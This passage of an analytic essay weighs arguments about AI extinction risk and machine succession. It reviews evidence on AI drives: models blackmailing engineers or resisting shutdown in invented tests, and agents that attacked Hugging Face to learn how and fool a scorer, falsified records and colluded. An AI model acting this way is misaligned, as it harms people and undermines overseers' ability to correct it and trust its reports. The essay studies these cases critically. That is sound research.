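For the 200 or so failed predictions on Thelot's mostly religious list, the rule gives 1/202, or about 0.5%. Counting only two failed predictions about technology, Teller's burning atmosphere and Yudkowsky's deadly nanotechnology, gives 1/4, or 25%. Neither figure is a serious estimate, because the rule gives a prophet's dream the same weight as an argument about how AI systems behave.

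Another problem with the record is that only survivors can look back on it. Imagine 1,000 planets whose inhabitants each face ten dangers in turn. If each danger has a 1% chance of killing everyone, about 904 of the planets will survive all ten. If the chance is 50%, about one will. In either case, historians on a surviving planet will find that none of the ten warnings of extinction came true. But historians on the one planet that survived the 50% risks would be badly wrong to conclude that such warnings are always false.

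The record still has some value. Suppose that 1,000 planets are safer and another 1,000 are more dangerous. Of the roughly 905 that survive, 904 are safer ones, so a historian who did not know which kind she lived on might reasonably bet that it was one of the safer ones. Philosophers disagree about whether people may reason from their own survival in this way. Even if they may, the bet covers only the dangers her planet has already faced, and a danger that works in a completely new way could be far worse.

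Smaller disasters provide better evidence because people survive to record them. If experts had often warned that some technology would kill a tenth of humanity, and had always been wrong, historians could count those failures without the same distortion. Pinker also notes that experts wrongly predicted nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities, but he admits that this "cuts both ways", since other experts dismissed inventions that soon appeared.

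Some predictions about what AI will never do have also failed. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" In 1996 he won a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue, but it stunned him by sacrificing a pawn in a way he had thought no computer would. The next year it beat him. Anyone who dismisses warnings about AI because earlier warnings failed should, by the same reasoning, dismiss claims about what AI will never do.

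Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that the past is a weak basis for predicting that AI will be safe. But they also predict from the past when they cite AI's "exponential" progress to argue that the danger is urgent. Past evidence is useful when the causes are likely to stay the same. Failed prophecies show that people often predict the end of the world without good reason, so a prediction alone deserves little weight. Those failures provide very little evidence about whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

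### Each side accuses the other

Each side in this dispute accuses the other of putting humans at the centre, which can mean either anthropomorphism or anthropocentrism. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits to things that may not have them, while anthropocentrism is treating humans as the standard for judging other minds or the value of the future. Someone who says a machine cannot really be intelligent because it does not think as we do is being anthropocentric without attributing any human trait to it.

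Sceptics such as Pinker accuse pessimists of anthropomorphism for expecting machines to want power. His word "parochial" also suggests anthropocentrism, because he thinks they have taken one type of human male as the model for all intelligence. Müller and Cannon raise a different question about human standards. They argue that if no set of goals is better than any other, calling extinction a "risk" means only that it is bad by the speaker's own ethics. Häggström considers this a straw man, and says that he discusses ethics almost every day despite doubting that objective moral truths exist.

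Pessimists in turn see anthropomorphism in the hope that a machine will develop a conscience, and anthropocentrism in Kasparov's assumption that a computer had to think like a person to play chess like one. Deep Blue had no passion for chess and found its moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions. LeCun and Zador observe that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent. Yudkowsky would reply that this only compares humans with one another, and that chimpanzees aren't intelligent enough to become chief executives. He thinks people judge intelligence on far too narrow a scale, and argues that on a scale that starts with an amoeba, the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny.

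One way to test an accusation of anthropomorphism is to restate the prediction without words for feelings. "The machine wants to live" can become "the system chooses actions that keep it running, because it completes more of its task that way". The restated prediction may be false, but it does not depend on the machine being like us. "The machine will resent working without pay" is harder to restate, because without the resentment there is no reason to expect the machine to act. "The machine will realise that killing is wrong" needs an extra premise linking what the machine knows to what it does, and Häggström and his opponents disagree about this premise.

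But attributing a human trait to a machine isn't always projection. LeCun and Zador wrote in 2019 about systems that had never had to evolve. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of text by people who did evolve, and who wrote about ambition, revenge and fear of death as well as kindness. A model could learn to imitate any of these without feeling anything, so it isn't necessarily free of them.

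## The case that being changed or succeeded by machines is not destruction

If machines take on human traits, people may come to see them as descendants instead of invaders. Some thinkers already do, and they would not call it destruction if machines changed or replaced humanity. They make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that people who fear for humanity are really afraid of losing the idea that each human is a separate individual who ranks above all other living things. The other is that machines could replace humanity altogether, and that this might be acceptable or even good.

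Neither claim makes extinction less likely. Suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance, and then becomes convinced that half of those cases would leave worthy machine successors. The chance they give extinction is still 10%, and they have only changed their mind about how bad it would be.

### Losing an idea of the human

Braidotti (2013), in *The Posthuman*, attacks classical European humanism for taking a rational, self-contained individual as its model human and the measure of all things. She argues that this model was also European and male, and that people who did not resemble him often counted as less than fully human. She proposes instead a "relational" self, made up partly of its connections to other people, animals, machines and the environment. One of her examples is Oscar Pistorius, who ran on carbon-fibre legs at the 2012 Olympics. If people were never sharply separate from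 their tools, then depending more on machines does not make them stop being human.

"Posthuman" in this sense describes the condition people already live in, "not some future dystopia", as Braidotti (2017) puts it in *Posthuman, All Too Human*, her lectures at Yale. She also rejects many AI enthusiasts' hope of escaping the body. Her book mentions a Finnish teenager who posted a video of himself in a T-shirt reading "Humanity is overrated" before killing eight people at his school in 2007. She insists that criticism of humanism has nothing to do with such hatred of people.

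A popular essay, *Will AI technology destroy humanity?*, makes a simpler version of the argument. It claims that people fear losing their individuality and their place at the top of a hierarchy, but would be better off without either. Working closely with AI might dissolve the boundary between self and others, much as some religions describe enlightenment, and leave compassion, empathy and love intact. The essay admits that this depends on collective life being better than individualism, which it does not establish. It also compares the future to a coin toss in which heads means that technology leads us to "wipe ourselves out". Those odds are far worse than Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", although the coin toss covers technology in general.

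Some people fear for their identity. But in the British survey by Cave and colleagues, more people were strongly concerned about AI replacing them than about becoming more machine than human, and Złotowski and colleagues also found that threats to identity usually mattered less than practical ones. So the fear the posthumanists have identified is probably not the main one.

Losing the idea of the individual could also do harm. Braidotti reports that feminists and theorists of race are suspicious of attempts to dismantle the status of the individual, which their own groups never fully gained. A woman who has only just won the right to own property and refuse a marriage may object to being told that the separate individual is an illusion.

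In her lectures, Braidotti suggests that "the human" now survives as a category mainly through "anxiety about survival, plus the fear of loss of privileges", and asks whose crisis it is. That is a good question about disempowerment, because an unregistered migrant who picks vegetables in a Spanish greenhouse has never had the influence that a chief executive might lose to a machine. The question is much less relevant to extinction, which would kill them both. Braidotti's philosophy also gives people more reason to prevent extinction, because a relational self needs somebody to relate to, and she writes of obligations to the generations to come.

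She does comment once on how likely extinction is, writing that with the population approaching eight billion, any talk of it "seems downright silly". But a large population gives a species little protection against a new danger. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in 1914.

### Machines as children

Moravec goes much further than Braidotti. In *Mind Children* (1988) he foresees a "postbiological" future in which humanity is swept aside by cultural change and "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He does not consider this oblivion, because the machines would be our offspring and would eventually surpass everything we know. According to the Social Science Research Council, he expected machines to equal people in both reasoning and dealing with a complex physical world within forty years, by about 2028.

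*No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's review of the book, describes Moravec's machines as a new branch on the tree of life. Unlike a usurper, who takes somebody's place, a new branch can grow without killing the old ones. The comparison with children also leaves out that most parents expect to live out their lives and see their grandchildren.

The best-known defender of succession today is the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why AI, or people whom AI has enhanced, will inevitably take over:

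1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

A pessimist could accept all four, and Patel does. None of them covers how the successors would treat people, and Sutton agrees that some outcomes would be bad. He is optimistic because he takes what he calls the point of view of the universe, which has progressed from dust and stars to planets, then to life, and now to designed beings. In *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, he recommends meeting this with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that people can choose whether to regard the machines as offspring or as strangers. That choice will not affect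 whether the machines leave people alive.

Patel objected that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that the present state of the world is "pretty bad". The title of his conversation with Faggella, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, expresses the same idea. But a person with no influence over a government still has a lot to lose if it decides to kill them.

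Sutton also thinks that peaceful coexistence is possible. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that, at a 2023 conference, Sutton proposed treating some advanced AI systems as citizens, though not, for example, self-driving cars. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so people and machines could too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google added that there are "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is hard to accept unless accidental extinctions, such as the dodo's, do not count. The more basic problem with Sutton's comparison is that people with different goals get along partly because they need each other and none is overwhelmingly powerful, and his fourth reason implies that this balance will not last.

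He thinks the public's fear is exaggerated, partly because AI has become so political (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025). The politics may explain some of the fear, but they do not make the transition safer.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Sutton mostly argues that succession will happen. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that it should. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, reaches this conclusion from five premises:

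1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally important feature of natural ones, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to give these creatures much better lives than human lives, free of ageing, cruelty and self-defeating desires.
3. Resources are limited, and the land, energy and materials that support people could support better lives if artificial creatures had them.
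4. If we can make the lives of later generations much better without giving up much ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people then alive.

Shiller therefore concludes that once such creatures are possible, people should bring about their own species' extinction. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation would have fewer children than the last, or would have artificial children instead. He says this would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but he does not claim that anyone has a duty to take part.

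The fourth premise needs the most explanation. Suppose people keep burning coal, and in two centuries the climate is terrible. Their decision also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer would never have existed if their ancestors had given up coal. As long as their lives are worth living, the decision makes nobody worse off. Most of us still think it was wrong to burn the coal. Shiller infers that what matters is how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. If it is wrong to choose a worse future for a small benefit to ourselves, he sees no good reason to deny that it is right to choose a better one at a small sacrifice.

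One could answer that people must not make the future worse than it was going to be, but need not make it better. Shiller replies that when the future depends so heavily on what we choose, there may be no fact about how it "was going to be". This reply is reasonable but proves less than he needs, because the duty to leave later generations a habitable planet could be strong while the reason to create happier beings is weak.

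He also considers three objections to the other premises. The first is that struggle may give life some of its meaning. He replies that designers could include whatever amount of struggle is best, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly that amount. The second is that medicine could improve people instead, but he expects starting from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies that evolution did not build for repair. The third is that humans contribute to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be more diverse still, perhaps alongside a token number of humans in small communities.

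### Who would agree to it?

The most obvious objection to succession is that living people would die or lose their place in the world without having agreed to it. Shiller's version avoids this better than Moravec's, but it probably could not lead to extinction if it stayed voluntary. Suppose 99% of the world's 8.3 billion people stopped having children and the other 1% carried on as before. If the descendants of that 1% felt the same way, and each generation replaced itself, there would still be about 83 million people centuries later. Eliminating them would require using force or taking away what they need to live, and without that, Shiller's plan becomes an argument for having fewer children.

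Sutton told Patel that he wants change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. If succession will happen whatever anyone decides, people can at most agree to how it happens, and those who dislike every version cannot refuse.

### Would the successors feel anything?

If the successors have no experiences, nobody will enjoy the better lives that are supposed to justify replacing us. Shiller accepts that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether anyone could know that an artificial mind is conscious, but he briefly argues that one could be. If networks of neurons control everything we do, and engineers can copy what neurons do, they should be able to build something that behaves as we do. We think other animals have experiences because they behave like us and their brains work in similar ways, so we would be under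 pressure to think the same of such a machine.

This argument is more persuasive for a machine that closely copies the brain than for a language model, whose descriptions of pain may only imitate human writing.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Imagine that the Earth can support either 8 billion people, whose lives score 60 out of 100 on average, or 16 billion artificial creatures whose lives score 90 if they are conscious and 0 if they are not. The totals, in billions of points, are

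people: 8 × 60 = 480  
conscious creatures: 16 × 90 = 1,440.

Someone who wanted only the highest expected total would choose replacement once the chance that the successors were conscious rose above one in three. At 40%, they would be accepting a 60% chance that the successors would experience nothing. Few people would want to take that gamble, and humanity could instead wait until it understood consciousness better. Extinction would be irreversible, while a century's delay would be a comparatively small loss if the successors might then flourish for millions of years.

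Uploading might avoid the problem if people became the machines themselves, but Torres (2025) argues in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that they would not. Two copies of an uploaded mind could run at once, one in France and one in China, and a single person cannot be in both places. This shows that the two copies cannot both be you, but not quite that a single copy would not be. Derek Parfit also argued that strict identity matters less than whether one's memories and character continue. Even on Parfit's view, an upload that felt nothing would hardly continue the person.

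### Attachment to humanity

Shiller thinks that people resist his conclusion because they are attached to their own species, and he compares this attachment to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. But an attachment is not always a prejudice. Most parents would refuse to exchange their child for a happier one, but that does not mean they think the other child's life matters less. They would be prejudiced if they denied the other child food or medicine. Similarly, Welsh speakers can want their language to survive without looking down on English.

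The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives another reason to care about humanity's survival. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that everyone alive will have a life of normal length but no more children will be born. He expects people would lose much of their interest in activities such as cancer research, political reform and perhaps even art, because these make sense as parts of a human history that continues after us. On his view, we depend on future people more than we realise. If he is right, Shiller's fifth premise is doubtful, because the last generation would lose a great deal even if nobody hurt them.

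Shiller would reply that the last humans would have their artificial children for company. Machines could carry on physics and music, though not the search for a cure for cancer, and some people might find this enough. That probably depends on whether they can see the machines as heirs, which Sutton treats as a choice of attitude. But a grieving parent cannot decide that a robot is their child, and people likewise cannot simply decide to love whatever replaces them.

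Someone who values humanity for its own sake may still owe something to machines that already exist and can suffer. Shiller's argument is stronger for these machines, because a conscious machine can have a claim to food, energy or freedom, whereas nobody is wronged when a machine is never built. Shiller would reject that last point, but then he has to explain why the happiness of a merely possible creature should count against living people's wish to have grandchildren.

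### The charge of eugenics

Torres objects to the whole idea on moral grounds. Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate the rest, and Torres accuses today's enthusiasts of wanting a new species to take over from all humans. Torres calls the plan to do this with digital beings "digital eugenics" and considers it a form of "pro-extinctionism".

Shiller's argument has some of the same structure. He takes the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the possible child who can expect the best life, and extends it from embryos to machines. He also answers the objection about diversity by comparing preserving humans with preserving disabilities that make people's lives worse. Anyone who finds that reasoning about disabled people offensive has grounds to distrust its extension to all of humanity.

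Shiller, however, rejects force, would let people have children, and does not rank one human group above another, whereas governments in the United States and Germany sterilised people against their will in the name of eugenics. Torres's comparison is therefore most useful as a warning about what might happen if powerful people adopted Shiller's idea. Eugenic ideals that sounded benevolent did lead to coercion, and a company or government that thought humans were an inefficient use of land might use force rather than wait for people to stop having children.

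Torres also distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors, so succession would be terminal but not final. According to Torres, enthusiasts hide the difference by including their posthuman descendants in the word "humanity", so that they can say they oppose human extinction while wanting our species to disappear. For example, a person who hoped for machine successors could have signed the 2023 statement on "the risk of extinction from AI" and meant only final extinction. Shiller, however, openly recommends "the extinction of the human race".

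It is unclear how many people in the AI industry want this. Torres concludes that the view is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley, and cites the Google co-founder Larry Page, who thinks digital minds are the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Torres also describes a 2025 symposium that Faggella held in San Francisco on creating a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. Some of the other evidence is weaker. The investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, but then said yes. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading, which does not show that he wants other people to disappear. A survey of AI researchers on this question would be more informative than these anecdotes.

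### Facts and values

Some parts of this dispute could be settled by finding out more about machines or about how people would behave, while others depend on what people care about:

| Question | Kind of question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Would the successors be conscious? | Fact | A tested theory of consciousness, which nobody has |
| Would people choose replacement freely? | Fact | Seeing what happens to those who refuse |
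| How many people would have to agree? | Value | Moral argument |
| Would the successors' lives be better than ours? | Both | Knowing what their lives are like, and agreeing on what makes a life good |
| If they were conscious and happy, would it still matter that no humans were left? | Value | Moral argument |

People often do not state the values behind their position. The podcast guests in *Why They Disagree* left 42.5% of their premises about values unstated, but only 9.1% of those about present facts. Their debate about AI companions is probably a better guide to the argument about succession than their debate about extinction, which was mostly about forecasts and causes. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of a company that makes such companions, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest them, but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner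 is the good that lonely people want. In the same way, Scheffler could accept everything Shiller predicts about happy machines and still think something irreplaceable had been lost.

Yudkowsky's disagreement with Sutton is more about facts. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only way, and a reliable one, to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. The best-known pessimist therefore opposes building superintelligence because he expects today's methods to produce something that neither cares about anyone nor has fun, not because he insists that the future belong to humans. Shiller and Faggella would need engineers to solve much the same problem of giving a machine the right goals to get the successors they hope for. Shiller would have no reason to step aside for a machine that killed everyone to calculate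 more digits of π, even though it would also be our artificial progeny.

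## What the behaviour of AI systems shows about their drives

Engineers cannot yet reliably give machines the goals they intend. AI models have blackmailed people in invented scenarios, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But so far there is little evidence that any of them values its own survival or wants to get rid of humans. They seem to have misbehaved while pursuing a task or imitating human writing.

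### How to recognise a drive

In this dispute, a drive is a lasting tendency to seek something nobody asked for, such as staying switched on. Suppose a model is working on a task, learns that an engineer is about to switch it off, and threatens him. It may do this because it values survival for its own sake, as an animal does. It may need to stay on to finish the task, as instrumental convergence predicts. It may be obeying an instruction to finish at any cost. Or it may be continuing the situation as a thriller writer would, because it learned from human writing.

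A single threat fits all four explanations. Researchers could tell them apart by changing the situation and watching whether the threats stop:

| Change | Survival for its own sake | A means to the task | Obedience | Acting out a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Continue | Stop | Stop | May continue |
| Nobody said "at any cost" | Continue | May continue | Stop | May continue |
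| The setting is dull | Continue | Continue | Continue | Stop |

People who think machines have no drives of their own would expect what the last two columns describe. Those who think capable agents acquire drives would expect what one of the first two describes, with the behaviour appearing in many unrelated tasks and becoming more common as models improve.

### Blackmail in an invented company

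In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several companies fictional ethical dilemmas. Typically, the model worked as an assistant with a strong goal, something threatened the goal or the model itself, and the model could avoid the threat by acting unethically. Anthropic's follow-up, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), confirms that some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

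In the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. An experimental model blackmailed someone in 65% of runs before the researchers gave it extra training. These figures do not show how often an AI assistant in a real office would resort to blackmail, because the tests deliberately created the opportunity.

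Anthropic's researchers now think their safety training had a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests had the model act through software tools. They believe that in this unfamiliar situation the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would.

One of their experiments supports this. When they gave the AI in a sabotage scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved considerably more often, though the rate under its own name was still quite high. If the AI protected itself only to finish its task, its name should make no difference. But the safety training may have changed only how the model behaves as Claude, and not how it behaves in other roles.

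### The chimpanzee who asked for oranges

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares such experiments to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The paper is about "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

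The ape research caused great excitement at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", which began "Give orange me give eat orange", suggested that he repeated signs until somebody gave him the orange.

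Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in research on AI, including reliance on anecdotes. People often repeat the story that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs. They seldom add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

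Critics also object to the lack of a control condition. In one experiment, models were told to shut down partway through a series of maths problems, and some prevented the shutdown. The critics propose giving a model an equally contradictory but harmless pair of messages, such as telling it to recommend one dessert and also that another is better. If the model wavers just as often over dessert, the shutdown experiment has shown that models handle conflicting instructions badly rather than that they want to live.

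They also object to words such as "pretend" and "willing", because a language model can play many characters, just as an actor can play a gangster without becoming one. They point out that Anthropic admits in its supplementary material that it designed the blackmail scenario to rule out other ways of reaching the goal and to put the model under strong pressure.

This is a good reason not to infer a survival instinct from the blackmail. It is less reassuring about safety because, unlike an actor with a prop gun, an AI agent playing a criminal may have access to a real bank account. The comparison with apes also fails here, because if Nim was not really using language, the only consequence was disappointment, whereas a threatening email still reaches someone even if the model that sent it was not really scheming.

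Summerfield and colleagues think AI systems could in principle scheme, since models learn from text full of human schemes and developers often reward something slightly different from what they want. They also suspect that the small, close-knit group behind much of the research on scheming is prone to seeing what it fears. That suspicion may be fair, but the lack of control conditions matters more, and any researcher could add them.

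### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The attack on Hugging Face avoids some of these objections, because nobody designed the situation to tempt a model into attacking a company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did in the attack and the reasoning they wrote down. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

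OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on practice programs. Each agent had to obtain a hidden piece of data by exploiting one specified weakness, but an estimated 30–40% of the tasks could not be solved that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read their records, and the agents could have had full marks by submitting the answers.

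This is strong evidence that AI agents can do harm in the course of a task without hatred or ambition. These agents were not simply obeying their instructions, which told them to use only the specified weakness. Many of them wrote that their actions were outside their task and unethical, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Häggström doubted that a machine that understood morality would necessarily act on it, and these agents could at least describe the moral problem without acting on it.

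The attack is poor evidence of a survival instinct. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, and some ended their own runs to get information for the others. They often had little to lose, because the agents recruiting them sought out agents that had almost used up their budget or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers". This may have come from training, since a researcher told the team that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

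The agents sought access, passwords and computing infrastructure, much as instrumental convergence predicts, but nothing in the findings suggests that they wanted to remove humans. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They falsified parts of their own records, mostly in small tests, but they were trying to deceive the scorer. When Hugging Face cut off the last of them, at least two noted that they had lost access and decided to wait. One of those seems to have thought the service was overloaded, so it is not a good example of an agent accepting human control.

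The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. People were hardly in their way until the end, so the agents' behaviour shows little about how they would treat people who obstructed them. The finding about motive also depends on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determines their behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which a hint changed a model's answer, but the model's reasoning often did not mention the hint.

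### Wrong goals or random errors

A machine that takes over the world has to pursue the wrong goal consistently for a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail in this way or just make a mess. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. "Incoherence" is variance as a share of the total error, so a model that makes the same mistake every time has an incoherence of 0%.

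Suppose the model is writing a program that either passes a test or fails it, and it passes in a proportion p of its attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is p, so bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). Together they make 1 − p, the failure rate. Dividing the variance by that total leaves p:

| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
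| 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 5 in 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

On a single test, a model's measured incoherence rises as the model gets better. A model that always fails counts as perfectly coherent, whether it is sabotaging the program it was asked to write or is unable to write it. Hägele and colleagues combine many tests, which makes the measure more informative, but it still cannot distinguish a wrong goal from a consistent lack of skill.

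Their clearest result is that models' errors become less consistent the longer the models reason or act. This held for multiple-choice questions, programming and questions about safety. It also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem, so the difficulty of the problems does not fully explain it.

Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, the larger ones failed more consistently on easy questions and more randomly on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, consistent error (bias) fell faster than random error (variance), which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will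 sometimes cause something like an industrial accident but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, criticises the researchers for sliding between their technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. The difference matters for extinction risk. An agent that picked a different harmful goal each time someone started it, but then stuck to that goal for a month, would be highly incoherent by the technical definition, yet anyone who met it would consider it dangerously single-minded.

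Random errors make long plans harder to complete. If a plan takes 500 steps and an agent has a 1% chance of losing track at each, it will finish about 0.7% of the time (0.99<sup>500</sup>). If the chance falls to 0.1%, it will finish about 61% of the time. Developers have good reason to reduce such errors, because useful work also takes many steps. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at a question reduces variance, though an agent in the real world often cannot undo one attempt and try again.

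The researchers also exclude an important case, in which a developer rewards the wrong thing. In their tasks, what they rewarded was close to what they wanted. Where it is not, they expect bias to become the main problem as models improve. The Hugging Face attack looks more like this case. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same unwanted end, although they were in contact with each other and so don't count as independent attempts.

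### Do stories of hostile AI make AI hostile?

If models learn how to behave from what people write about AI, warnings about hostile AI might help to make it hostile. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Anthropic believes the original source of Claude's blackmail threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

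Anthropic's evidence that stories about badly behaved AIs make models misbehave is indirect. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, and it misbehaved less often. But this training could reduce misbehaviour even if stories about bad AIs hadn't caused it.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly by training four versions of a small language model from scratch on different text. One version's text included extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly in high-stakes situations. A second version got the same proportion of documents in which AIs behaved well, and a third was trained on text with most discussion of AI removed. Each model answered thousands of questions about what an AI assistant would do, choosing between a good and a bad action. The questions were divided into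 two sets, and the extra documents covered only the situations in the first.

| Training text | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories of bad AI raised the rate of bad choices by only six points, to 51%, and had no effect on questions about situations they did not cover. A model choosing at random would choose badly 50% of the time, so 51% is little evidence of evil. Because training is expensive, Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so the six-point rise might be partly luck.

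Removing text about AI made a bigger difference, which suggests that ordinary web text has some bad influence. But the filter removed news and research about AI as well as stories about villains such as HAL, so the experiment does not show that frightening stories were responsible. The good examples had by far the largest effect.

Developers then normally put a model through post-training, which teaches it to be helpful and safe. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, against 9% for the one trained with good examples. The model trained with extra stories of bad AI did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. But when they added such stories only near the end of the first stage of training,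 some of the harm lasted.

These were small models answering two-option questions, not agents with tools, so the effect could be larger or smaller in the most advanced systems. On this evidence, people who warn about AI have little reason to keep quiet for fear of making it worse, and developers have good reason to add better examples.

### How developers assess their own models

Anthropic's recent results look excellent. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test that includes blackmail.

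Kutasov and colleagues explain why a blackmail rate of zero can mislead. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas much like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very unlike the test it misbehaved far more often than several later models. Training a model on something close to the test can therefore hide a problem without solving it.

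Other methods seem to work better. When the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on examples that only showed an AI refusing to misbehave, its average rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well, even though these conversations were nothing like the test.

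Anthropic did not train later Claude models on the imitation dilemmas, so their scores of zero are better evidence. Their training data may still have included descriptions of the test, because Anthropic published it in 2025 and models are trained on text from the internet. A score of zero also does not rule out rare failures. A model that misbehaved once in every 334 runs on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. The same model would fail about 3,000 times in a million similar situations.

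A good score today is also compatible with Evan Hubinger's warning about superintelligence. He is one of the co-authors of *Teaching Claude Why*.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, which makes the findings more convincing than a company's account of itself, but it kept considerable control over the investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. Their agreement with the company excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that, apart from the removals they marked, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

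The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further, with independent researchers checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the company's remedies would address its cause. They would also examine whether an agent would have been willing to do something more severe, a question METR and Redwood could not examine in the Hugging Face case. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

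## Whether AI could gain the power to kill everyone

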